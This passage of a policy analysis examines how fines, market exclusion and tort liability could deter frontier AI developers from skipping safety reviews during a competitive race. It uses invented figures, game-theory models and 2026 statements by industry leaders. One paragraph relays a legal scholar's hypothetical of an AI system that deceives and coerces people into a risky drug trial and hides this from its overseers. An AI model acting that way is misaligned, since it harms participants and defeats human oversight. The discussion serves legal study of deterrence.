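Under California's laws, the total penalty depends on what a court treats as one violation. In a case about Johnson & Johnson's marketing, which had played down the risks of a surgical implant called pelvic mesh, the violations were counted by the number of written and spoken marketing communications, according to Bloomberg Law's *J&J Seeks SCOTUS Review of $302 Million Fine in Pelvic Mesh Case* (2022). The trial court found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of a separate law on false advertising. It fined the company $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of nearly $344 million. Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson* explains that the appeal court removed nearly $42 million for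 spoken sales talks because there was no evidence of what the sales staff had said. A company that sends out many documents could therefore plausibly face 200,000 violations.

A skipped review is harder to count as many violations. A court could treat it as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $2,500, or count each of the 42 days, for a maximum of $105,000. It could also count every Californian customer who received the unreviewed model, and with a million customers (another invented figure) the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A $2,500 penalty is trivial beside the $500 million gain, while $2.5 billion would deter the developer if the chance of detection were above 20 percent. SB 53's penalty section doesn't specify how to count this kind of breach either, and even counting a violation for each day would bring the maximum to only $42 million.

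The suit against OpenAI also raises the question of how to count violations. If each of the more than 80 losses of control in the complaint counted as a single violation, the maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law would be little more than $200,000. Counting by affected people or individual intrusions could make it far higher. California is also asking for other remedies, which don't depend on the count.

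A high count of violations doesn't guarantee a high total penalty, because judges also choose the amount per violation. In a case against Ashford University, an online college, the court counted every misleading sales call, including repeat calls to the same person. But it set the penalty at only $9 a call, for a total of about $22 million, according to the law firm Severson & Werson. At that rate, the million customers in the review example would produce a penalty of $9 million. Defendants can also argue that a total is unconstitutionally excessive.

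Businesses object to the uncertainty. The American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns to limit civil liability, complains in *Brief Calls on SCOTUS to Review Near Limitless Per Violation Civil Penalties* that the court in the Johnson & Johnson case counted each printed item that it estimated had been ordered to California. The association has an interest in lower penalties, but its objection should also worry people who want penalties to deter. A developer deciding whether to skip a review has to guess how a judge will count violations years later. If it sees a 10 percent chance of a $2.5 billion penalty, based on one violation per customer, and expects almost nothing otherwise, the expected penalty is only about $250 million, and less after allowing for the chance of not being caught.

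A legislature can avoid this by defining the violation in the statute. Illinois does so for its disclosure statements, with a daily penalty. A daily penalty would have to be about $12 million to offset the gain in the review example over 42 days, even if detection were certain.

### Scaling the fine to harm, gain or turnover

Instead of a fixed amount per violation, a legislature can tie the penalty to something that grows with the case.

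Economists usually start by basing the fine on harm. If a developer expects to pay for all the damage it does to others, it will take every precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer gained. In a race, however, part of the gain is profit taken from a rival. A smaller developer might gain $10 million by skipping a test, including $6 million in profit from customers it took from a rival, while imposing an expected harm of $7 million on the public. A fine of $7 million leaves the developer $3 million ahead, so it skips the test. Yet the overall result is a loss of $3 million, because the developer gains $10 million while the rival and the public lose $13 million. To prevent this, a fine based on harm would have to include the rival's loss, but that loss looks much the same in the accounts as one caused by lawful competition.

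Harm is also hard to measure when no accident has happened. To set a fine for a near miss, the regulator would need to know the probability of a rare accident, and even the developer's own engineers may disagree about that.

A fine based on the gain directly targets the developer's incentive to cut safety, and it works whether or not anyone gets hurt. But it can fail completely if the regulator underestimates the gain. A regulator that believed the delay would only postpone sales might estimate the gain at $230 million and set the fine at $240 million. If the true gain were $500 million, the developer would pay the fine and keep more than half of the gain. The developer also holds most of the evidence about its sales plans and has a strong incentive to argue that the early release made little difference. Overestimating the gain does less damage because a developer that complies pays nothing,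 but if the rules are vague or courts make mistakes, even careful developers will spend money protecting themselves from the fine. A gain-based fine also doesn't depend on how dangerous the breach was.

Turnover is much easier to establish, since companies report it every year and auditors check it, but it has no necessary connection with the breach. If three companies each gained $500 million by skipping the same review, a limit of 3 percent of turnover would cap the fine at $30 million for a specialist laboratory with a turnover of $1 billion, $600 million for the developer in the review example, and $6 billion for a conglomerate with $200 billion from advertising and cloud services. The limit is far too low to deter the laboratory, which may be the one most tempted to gamble. For the conglomerate, a chance of detection just over 8 percent would be enough to make the expected fine exceed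 the gain.

Growth makes the problem worse, because Article 101 bases the limit on the previous year's turnover. If the developer in the review example doubled its sales this year, its gain from the six weeks would probably rise too, but the limit would stay at $600 million until the following year. The limit is a fixed €15 million only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

The gain is therefore a better guide than turnover to how large a fine needs to be, though turnover is more useful for checking what the company can pay. A statute could use both by setting the maximum fine at a percentage of turnover or a multiple of the gain, whichever is higher.

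### Duties that a small fine can secure

A $1 million limit is far too small to deter a developer that stands to gain $500 million, but many of the duties in these laws cost very little. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists SB 53's main obligations, which include publishing a safety framework, publishing a report on each new model, and reporting serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. If preparing an incident report took $50,000 of staff time (an invented figure), a $1 million penalty would outweigh the saving as long as the chance of a penalty was above 5 percent. The chance should be much higher for published documents, since anyone can see that a framework is missing from the company's website.

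Illinois will require an annual independent audit from 2028, which costs more. If an audit cost $2 million, a developer would save money by skipping the first one and paying a $1 million penalty. The second time, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, so skipping would no longer save money. The attorney general would probably notice a skipped audit, because the developer has to send in a copy of each report.

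Reporting an incident is cheap only if the report itself doesn't harm the developer. A developer that expects a report to cost it $30 million in lawsuits and lost customers won't file one to avoid a $1 million penalty, even if it is certain to be caught. Illinois reduces that cost by exempting incident reports from public-records requests, although the attorney general still receives them.

The EU is better able to deter developers from refusing to hand over information. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, points out that the Commission can fine a developer for the refusal alone. The fine has the same 3 percent limit as the fine for the underlying breach, and the Commission always knows when a company has refused to answer. So the developer in the review example would gain little by withholding the records of its skipped review. It might do better by sending false records,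 which carry the same maximum fine but are harder to detect.

The American state laws apply the same low limit on penalties to cheap and expensive duties. The developer in the review example could publish every required document and file every report on time, because that costs less than the penalties. It could then skip the review, openly admit it, and pay $1 million for breaking its own framework.

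## Predicting how rivals respond

In the review example, a company gains $500 million by skipping its review only if its rival carries out its own. If the rival also skips its review, neither company gets ahead. To predict a penalty's effect, we therefore have to work out what both companies will do.

### The two-firm calculation

Suppose the two companies are alike and each has to decide without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one company's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with the case where both review. The figures are invented, like the rest of the example, and don't yet include a penalty.

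| | Rival reviews | Rival skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer reviews | 0 | −900 |
| Developer skips | +500 | −100 |

If both companies skip the review, neither gets the $600 million advantage in the earlier calculation, because it came from being ahead. Each company still saves $50 million on the review and expects to lose $150 million from accidents, so it ends up $100 million worse off. A company that reviews while its rival skips loses $900 million, mostly because customers sign up with the rival and stay there.

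Skipping is the better choice in both columns, by $500 million if the rival reviews and by $800 million if the rival skips. With these figures, the fear of falling behind is a stronger reason to skip than the hope of getting ahead. So both companies skip, and each ends up with $100 million less than if both had reviewed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An expected penalty lowers the payoff from skipping. Reviewing still brings 0 or −900, depending on the rival.

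| Expected penalty | Skipping if the rival reviews | Skipping if the rival skips | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | +200 | −400 | Skip, whatever the rival does |
| 600 | −100 | −700 | Do the same as the rival |
| 900 | −400 | −1,000 | Review, whatever the rival does |

An expected penalty below $500 million does not change what the companies do. At $300 million, both still skip the reviews, and each is now $400 million worse off. The state collects fines but gets no reviews, as sceptics of penalties expect.

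A penalty between $500 million and $800 million creates an assurance game, in which each company prefers to review if its rival does and skip if its rival doesn't. Both companies reviewing and both skipping are stable outcomes, because neither company can do better by changing its choice alone. The same law could therefore produce full compliance or none, depending on what the companies expect of each other. Above $800 million, these expectations no longer matter, because reviewing is the best choice whatever the rival does.

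A company in the middle range has to guess. Let E be the expected penalty in millions of dollars, and let q be the chance, in the developer's opinion, that its rival will review. Skipping then brings 500q + 800(1 − q) − E more than reviewing, so the developer reviews when

q > (800 − E) / 300.

At an expected penalty of $550 million, a company will do a review only if it is at least 83 percent sure that its rival will do one too. That threshold falls to 50 percent at $650 million and 17 percent at $750 million. A regulator that can't raise the penalty can still get more reviews by making each company more confident that the other will do one.

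This makes the European Union's limit on fines look weaker than it did for one company alone. The maximum fine for this developer is $600 million. Even if detection were certain, that fine would only produce an assurance game, in which the developer reviews if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, a fine just above $5 billion would deter only a developer that was practically certain its rival would review. The fine would have to exceed $8 billion to deter a developer that expected its rival to skip the review.

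The example so far covers only one release. If the two companies expect to compete over many, a developer might review because its rival would respond to a skipped review by skipping from then on. Without a penalty, skipping gains a developer $500 million now but costs it $100 million at each later release. The threat of retaliation is then enough to deter skipping only if, after each release, the chance of another like it is more than five in six. An expected penalty of $300 million cuts the immediate gain to $200 million and raises the later cost to $400 million per release, so a one-in-three chance of another release is enough. A penalty that fails when there is only one release might therefore work in a long rivalry, provided that each company can tell whether the other has skipped and that one early release doesn't decide the race.

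### Closer rivals and more rivals

The two-firm calculation treats care as a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) lets each team choose any level of care between 0 and 1. A team's progress is its skill minus its care, and the team with the most progress builds the first powerful AI. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe, so a winner with a care level of 0.2 has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

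When two teams know each other's skill, the leader's care depends on the size of its lead. If the leader is ahead by d in skill and its level of care is s, the second team can win by taking slightly less care than s − d. Winning this way gives the second team a payoff of about s − d, while staying behind gives it (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. It therefore overtakes if s is greater than d/e, so the leader must keep its level of care at or below d/e to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the winner's level of care is 0.2. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows a level of 0.5. A race is therefore most dangerous when it is close and the companies hate losing to each other.

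Surprisingly, the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take less care. A regulator would therefore have to treat disclosure of safety reviews differently from disclosure of capabilities. In the assurance game, it helps if companies can see that their rivals carried out a review, but publishing how capable an unreleased model is could speed up the race. Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include regulators or fines, and its race has a single prize with no income along the way.

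More competitors can also make the race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

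The model also has a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, and above it they race even though they expect achieving it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Tan finds a similar result for a race between the United States and China in *The Suicide Region*. Fear of a shared disaster may therefore do little to slow a company that thinks its rivals will cause the disaster anyway. An expected penalty doesn't have this weakness, because a company can avoid it by taking care itself.

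In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work alongside its other research. If so, a fine too small to deter could increase the risk by taking money from a company that would have spent some of it on safety. This is an inference, since the main policy results concern mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and cautious public projects. The model does not settle how large a fine for a skipped review should be.

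### When sanctions help and when they over-regulate

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask in *To regulate or not* when a race needs regulation. In their model, companies earn a small income in each round of development, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A safe company pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe company skips them and moves faster, at speed s, but has a probability p of losing everything it has earned in a disaster. Companies tend to copy whichever strategy has been more successful, rather than calculating the best one in advance, and the researchers work out which strategy becomes common in the long run.

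If the prize is close, the small income along the way hardly matters. Take the prize per unit of time as 1. Two safe companies get half each, and two unsafe ones get s(1 − p)/2 each, because they finish faster but may lose everything. Safety is better for the group when the first amount is larger, which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

An unsafe company that races a safe one takes the whole prize, worth s(1 − p), and the safe one gets nothing. A company that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe does better by being safe only if

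p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Han and colleagues use these two conditions to divide races into three zones. If unsafe companies move 50 percent faster (s = 1.5), the boundaries are at about 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, companies become safe without regulation because the danger to themselves is so great. Between 33 and 78 percent is the dilemma zone, where safety would be better for the group but companies end up unsafe, so regulation can help. Below 33 percent is what the researchers call an innovation zone, where taking risks is better for the group. They would regard rules in this zone as over-regulation, because enforcing safety would lower the group's average payoff.

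This average counts only the companies in the race. With a disaster risk of 10 percent, racing unsafely is worth 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 to the group, compared with 1 for racing safely, so the race is in the innovation zone. If a disaster also caused public harm worth five times the prize (an invented figure), the value would fall to 1.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6, and safety would be the better choice for society. Han and colleagues find that the zones stay the same when the other racers share the damage, but a regulator also has to count everyone outside the race. That makes the innovation zone smaller than in the model, though it may not disappear for harmless products.

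In the model, a company that the authorities catch being unsafe earns nothing in that round. In a short race, this penalty deters nobody because a round's income is tiny compared with the prize, much like a fine below $500 million in the review example. The chance of being caught therefore appears in neither formula for the short race. In a long race, where steady income matters more than the final prize, unsafe companies become rare once the chance of being caught or the risk of disaster is high enough.

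A sanction that slows a company down works better. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a safe company can punish an unsafe one by reducing its speed in later rounds, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research with it. Punishing also slows the safe company. If both lose the same amount of speed, and it is enough to stop the unsafe company completely, safe behaviour prevails across the whole dilemma zone when the prize is large, but the punisher stops too. A public authority could impose the delay without slowing the safe company, but the model doesn't cover this.

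Han and colleagues also test rewards for safe companies, such as sharing knowledge or staff to speed up their development. In several of their scenarios, rewards make companies safer without the over-regulation that punishment can cause. Their results also cast some doubt on the hope that rivals will keep each other careful through repeated contact. When the prize is close, adding companies that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move makes no difference, because an unsafe company can win before the retaliation matters.

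### Weak rules that backfire

A rule can lower safety even when every company obeys it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for one field, such as medicine. The developer moves first. Both can spend money on performance and safety, and they share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both.

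Suppose, with invented numbers, that without any rule the developer brings safety to 6 and the specialist raises it to 10. The regulator then requires the specialist to reach at least 9. The developer can stop at 3 because it knows the specialist must make up the difference, and the finished product ends up at 9 instead of 10. Laufer and colleagues find that this happens only when the minimum is no higher than the level the two would have reached without the rule. They prove it for a broad class of cost functions, as long as both companies would have put some money into safety and performance anyway.

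The effect doesn't occur when the minimum applies only to the general-purpose developer. Suitable minimums for both companies can even leave both better off, because each can spend on safety without worrying that the other will take advantage. A penalty above $800 million also leaves both companies in the review example better off, since each would rather have both review than both skip. The state AI laws described earlier mainly target large developers, so this form of backfiring is less of a concern with those laws than with rules on the businesses that use AI.

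The model has only one general-purpose developer, so that developer has no one to race. The model also treats penalties as strict enough that companies either meet the minimum or leave the market. They can't choose to break the rule and pay the penalty, as the developer in the review example can.

### Whether developers would slow down together

If frontier developers are already in an assurance game, a small additional penalty or reliable information about rivals might be enough to make them careful. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they will cut corners even when they trust each other. Some of their leaders discussed slowing down together in 2026, and their statements give some clues about which game they are in.

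In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access to check its safety practices, a step to which he committed Anthropic immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would adopt common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments. He argued that coordinated pacing would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

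Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk was more guarded, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from public release.

These statements fit an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma equally well. In both games, each company prefers joint restraint to a joint race, so each has good reason to call for everyone to slow down. The games differ in what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals had slowed. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would speed up and take the $500 million. We can't tell from a company's public appeal for restraint whether it would do that. In the UChicago Harris article, Bueno de Mesquita similarly says that companies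 may support common rules because these relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals, and that such support need not be purely public-spirited.

A company's unilateral actions are better evidence. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had taken first steps towards voluntarily following his proposed law, including delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. If that delay is as costly as he suggests, Anthropic accepted a loss that no company in the two-firm game would accept without a penalty. Perhaps its leaders fear an accident so much that the fear works like a self-imposed penalty. In the review example, an extra $600 million of expected accident losses would create an assurance game, just as a fine would.

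Another of Anthropic's measures suggests how much its restraint depends on others. The company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Reuters observed that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Waiting two weeks alone, but two or three months if rivals have to wait too, is roughly what an assurance game predicts. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a longer wait for everyone, and it might choose a short wait of its own to help its reputation.

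The delay may also have cost less than it seems. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected a heavy loss. Amodei thinks careful companies get something in return. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. In the review example, suppose a careful company gained $200 million worth of staff and customers whenever its rival was careless. The penalty needed to make reviewing the best choice in every case would fall from $800 million to $600 million. The lower threshold would stay at $500 million, because a company doesn't stand out for being careful when its rival is careful too.

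Sceptics give a less flattering explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the proposed rules would protect established companies from newcomers. A leader gains more from joint restraint than a follower. Suppose joint restraint is worth $200 million to the leader, because it preserves the lead, and costs the follower the same amount. If the other figures stay the same, an expected penalty above $300 million would keep the leader careful when its rival is careful, but the follower would need one above $700 million. So a regulator shouldn't base everyone else's penalty on the leader's enthusiasm. Altman's support partly answers the sceptics' objection, since Karpf describes OpenAI as losing to Anthropic, though OpenAI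 also had reasons to appear careful after the attack on Hugging Face.

Google's position is harder to interpret. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also backed Amodei's call, but Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. The releases show that supporting a slower race doesn't commit a company to slowing down first. They don't prove that Google skipped any safety work, and they can't have been an attempt to exploit Anthropic's delay, because Anthropic announced it afterwards.

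Amodei doesn't appear to expect all his rivals to cooperate either. The American Conservative quotes him calling regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate voluntarily. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his argument that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. If even one close competitor is in a prisoner's dilemma, the others can't count on its restraint. In the review example, only an expected penalty above $800 million would then keep them careful.

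The companies could try to build trust by signing an agreement, but Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding, might prevent a coordinated pause. A law that requires the same review of every company would avoid much of this problem, because the companies wouldn't need to make a deal with each other. Embedded evaluators could also help the companies trust each other, but thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

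On balance, the leaders' statements are good evidence that several large developers would prefer to slow down if everyone else did too. Anthropic's conduct suggests that it may be in an assurance game or may need no penalty at all, at least for some precautions. There is much less evidence about the other developers, so it would be unwise to set a penalty on the assumption that they will be careful whenever their rivals are.

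### Rivals the law does not reach

Penalties on domestic developers can't change the choice of a foreign company that has no assets or sales in the country. Suppose the rival in the review example is such a company. It pays no penalty, so it skips the review whatever the developer does. The developer then knows it is in the right-hand column of the first table, where skipping is worth $800 million more than reviewing. The middle range disappears, and an expected penalty of $600 million, which could have kept two domestic rivals careful, no longer has any effect. A penalty of $900 million would still make the developer review, but the developer would lose $900 million by reviewing, and the foreign model would still come out unreviewed.

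Governments have this problem in mind when they discuss China. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei himself opposes a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The reaction in China gave him little reason to expect a joint slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

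How much a foreign rival matters depends on how far behind it is. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that the leading American laboratories are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Even a company only four months behind couldn't overtake the leader during a single six-week review. The $900 million loss is calculated for a rival that is ready to take the developer's customers at once, so it fits another American laboratory better than a rival that is months behind.

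Repeated reviews are a bigger problem. If each one delayed the domestic developer by six weeks and the foreign company never stopped, a four-month lead would be gone by the third review, a six-month lead by the fifth and a one-year lead by the ninth. This assumes the foreign company would keep its pace without the domestic developer's models to learn from. thezvi doubts that China would push the frontier much further if American companies slowed down. If that is right, the lead would last longer. Reviews could also overlap with other work, in which case a six-week review would delay the release by less than six weeks.

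A government can reach some foreign companies through their sales. The EU's AI Act, for example, already applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. If a foreign developer refuses to pay a fine, the authorities can try to keep its products off the market. This threat can't cost the developer more than the market is worth to it. Suppose the developer gains $500 million by skipping the review and expects to earn $2 billion in the regulator's market over the next few years (another invented figure). If the chance of detection is one in ten, the threat of exclusion costs it $200 million on average, so it skips the review. At a one-in-two chance, the average cost rises to $1 billion, and it does the review. If following the rules cost more than $2 billion, it would leave the market.

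Large markets have more influence over developers than small ones, and countries have more influence when they impose the same requirements. Even then, a developer that sells mostly at home would be hard to influence, and a government may help a developer bear the loss if it considers that developer strategically important.

Market access is even less useful against developers of open-weight models, who publish the files that make up a trained model so that anyone can download and run it. The developer may earn little from the model in the regulator's market, and a sales ban there doesn't remove the copies people already have. A regulator can still penalise domestic cloud companies that host the model and businesses that build products with it. But a weak rule that applies only to these businesses is the kind that backfires in the model by Laufer and colleagues. The foreign developer could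 do less safety work and leave the rest to the domestic companies that adapt its model. To avoid this, the regulator would have to require more safety than such products would reach without the rule, and accept that some domestic companies would stop using the model.

Export controls slow foreign rivals. According to Diario TI, Amodei wants to pair new domestic rules with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres. If these measures kept the foreign company too far behind to win customers during a six-week review, the domestic developer would no longer lose $900 million by being careful, and a smaller penalty would be enough to deter it. The measures would not make the foreign company's own models safer, and they would also slow a foreign developer that was already careful.

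## Covering harm larger than the developer can pay

Suppose that skipping the review in our example adds half a percentage point to the chance of an accident that does $200 billion of damage. The expected harm is 0.5 percent of $200 billion, or $1 billion. But the developer owns only $30 billion, and a court can't take more than that. The developer therefore counts only 0.5 percent of $30 billion, which is the $150 million expected loss we have used so far, and ignores the other $850 million.

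### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay the damages a court might order. The economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986 how this affects the care people take. As *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) explains, people who can't pay all the damages disregard any liability beyond their assets, which weakens deterrence, and their victims aren't fully compensated. The developer in the review example would pay the same for an accident that does $30 billion of damage as for one that does $200 billion.

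If the developer had to count the missing $850 million, it would do the review. With a careful rival, it would lose $350 million by skipping instead of gaining $500 million. With a careless rival, skipping would leave it $50 million worse off than reviewing, because $850 million exceeds the $800 million threshold in the two-firm calculation. In this example, the race makes skipping profitable only because other people would bear most of the damage.

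Some AI developers are much harder to bankrupt than others. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, examines which of them could survive a $20 billion liability. He found in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many AI start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money if the accident hadn't scared investors away.

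A company's owners may also have more to lose than its present assets. Trout points out that the standard model ignores future profits. Suppose bankruptcy would also cost the owners in the review example $100 billion in future profits (an invented figure). They would then count an extra $500 million in expected losses from skipping the review, and would gain nothing by skipping it when the rival reviews. But a developer that expected the government to rescue it would count less than $150 million in expected losses.

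Trout doubts that judgment-proofness is the main problem. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman or Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. He thinks the race for market share matters more. In the review example, raising the developer's assets from $30 billion to $80 billion would also have little effect. It would add only $250 million to the developer's expected loss, because $80 billion is still far less than the damage.

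### The deterrence trap

Fines, like damages, are limited by what the developer can pay. In 1981 the legal scholar John Coffee gave the example of a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of catching it is below 10 percent, no fine it can pay will deter it. Coffee called this the deterrence trap. For the developer in the review example, this happens when the chance of detection is below about 1.7 percent.

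A fine far smaller than a company's total assets can still do serious damage. Coffee was also concerned about the other people it would hurt, such as employees who lose their jobs and creditors who aren't repaid. Fining a frontier developer could also hurt businesses that have built products on its models. A judge may reduce the fine to limit this harm, and the developer can anticipate that. If its managers expect a court to cut a $6 billion fine to $1 billion, the expected penalty at a one-in-ten chance of detection falls from $600 million to $100 million, and skipping the review becomes profitable again.

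But bankruptcy doesn't have to close the business. A court can sell the company or hand it to its creditors, so the shareholders lose their stake but many of the staff keep working. Coffee's own solution was an equity fine, which a company pays by issuing new shares to a fund for victims. The existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company, but it keeps its cash. This could suit an AI developer whose shares are worth far more than its assets. If the shares in the review example were worth $200 billion (another invented figure), a fund that ended up with a tenth of them would hold $20 billion. The fund would have to sell its shares before an accident or a failed model made them worthless.

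### Strict liability

Under ordinary American negligence law, victims have to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to activities that stay dangerous even when everyone is careful. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives the example of blasting with dynamite, which can always throw debris somewhere unexpected.

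The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. In *Strict liability is gaining traction* (2026), Kahn reports growing support for the idea after a series of incidents with AI agents.

Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win, but it doesn't give the developer more money to pay them. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that when an accident would bankrupt the developer, strict liability can lead to less care than a negligence rule would. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible accident that would do $200 billion in damage. The table shows what each level of safety would cost this developer under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

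| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of the accident | Expected loss of assets | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 50 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 5 | 205 |

The developer chooses the basic measures because they have the lowest total cost to it, although they leave the public with an expected harm of $2 billion. Under negligence, a court could decide that reasonable care requires the advanced measures. A developer that took them would spend $50 million and owe nothing after an accident, compared with $60 million for the basic measures.

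Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to take the comprehensive measures. By his own figures, that incentive is too weak, because the measures cost $200 million and the developer's expected loss is only $100 million even if it does nothing. If a court insisted on the comprehensive measures, the developer would fall back on the basic ones.

### Weil's damages for near misses

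In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes combining strict liability with a new kind of punitive damages. He argues that since nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, courts should make developers pay for the risk beforehand. Courts would do this in what he calls warning shots, cases where an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

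In Weil's example, an AI system deceives and coerces people into joining a risky drug trial and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. It therefore adds $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant.

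In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for one victim's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm the developer could not pay for. CP is the victim's compensation, and CT is the total expected harm the developer could pay for, so CP/CT is the victim's share of that total. EP measures how closely the victim's type of injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average of this measure over all the injuries the developer could pay for. The last fraction makes awards larger for injuries whose prevention would also help prevent a catastrophe.

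In the review example, N is $850 million. Suppose that a smaller accident, which does $100 million of damage, leads to a court judgment after 10 percent of skipped reviews. CT is then $10 million, and if every injury is equally connected to the larger risk, the victims together receive

$850 million × (100 / 10) × 1 = $8.5 billion.

Only one skipped review in ten leads to a case, so the developer has to pay $8.5 billion in each case. It then pays the missing $850 million per skipped review on average, so it does the review whatever its rival does.

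Courts would have to be careful with CT, which Weil defines as expected harm but suggests estimating from the harm the system has actually done. In the review example, that estimate would be $100 million, which would reduce the award to $850 million. The developer would pay this after only one skipped review in ten, so its expected cost per skipped review would be $85 million. The drug trial doesn't have this problem, because Weil in effect treats the injuries and the lawsuit as certain.

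The proposal also needs enough warning shots. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil says that if there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but that if there are only ten, they probably won't deter the most extreme risks. The review example has 20 judgments for every catastrophe, which is enough for a $200 billion accident. But if fewer than 2.8 percent of skipped reviews led to judgments, each judgment would have to exceed $30 billion, and the developer again couldn't pay. Judgments become rarer when victims decide not to sue, as Hugging Face did after the July attack.

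A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely, for example by fixing only the faults that customers notice. Weil concedes this in replies to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and wants courts to give heavy weight to the link between the injury and the catastrophic risk. The formula can do this only if someone can measure that link.

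### Whether a court could award $8.5 billion

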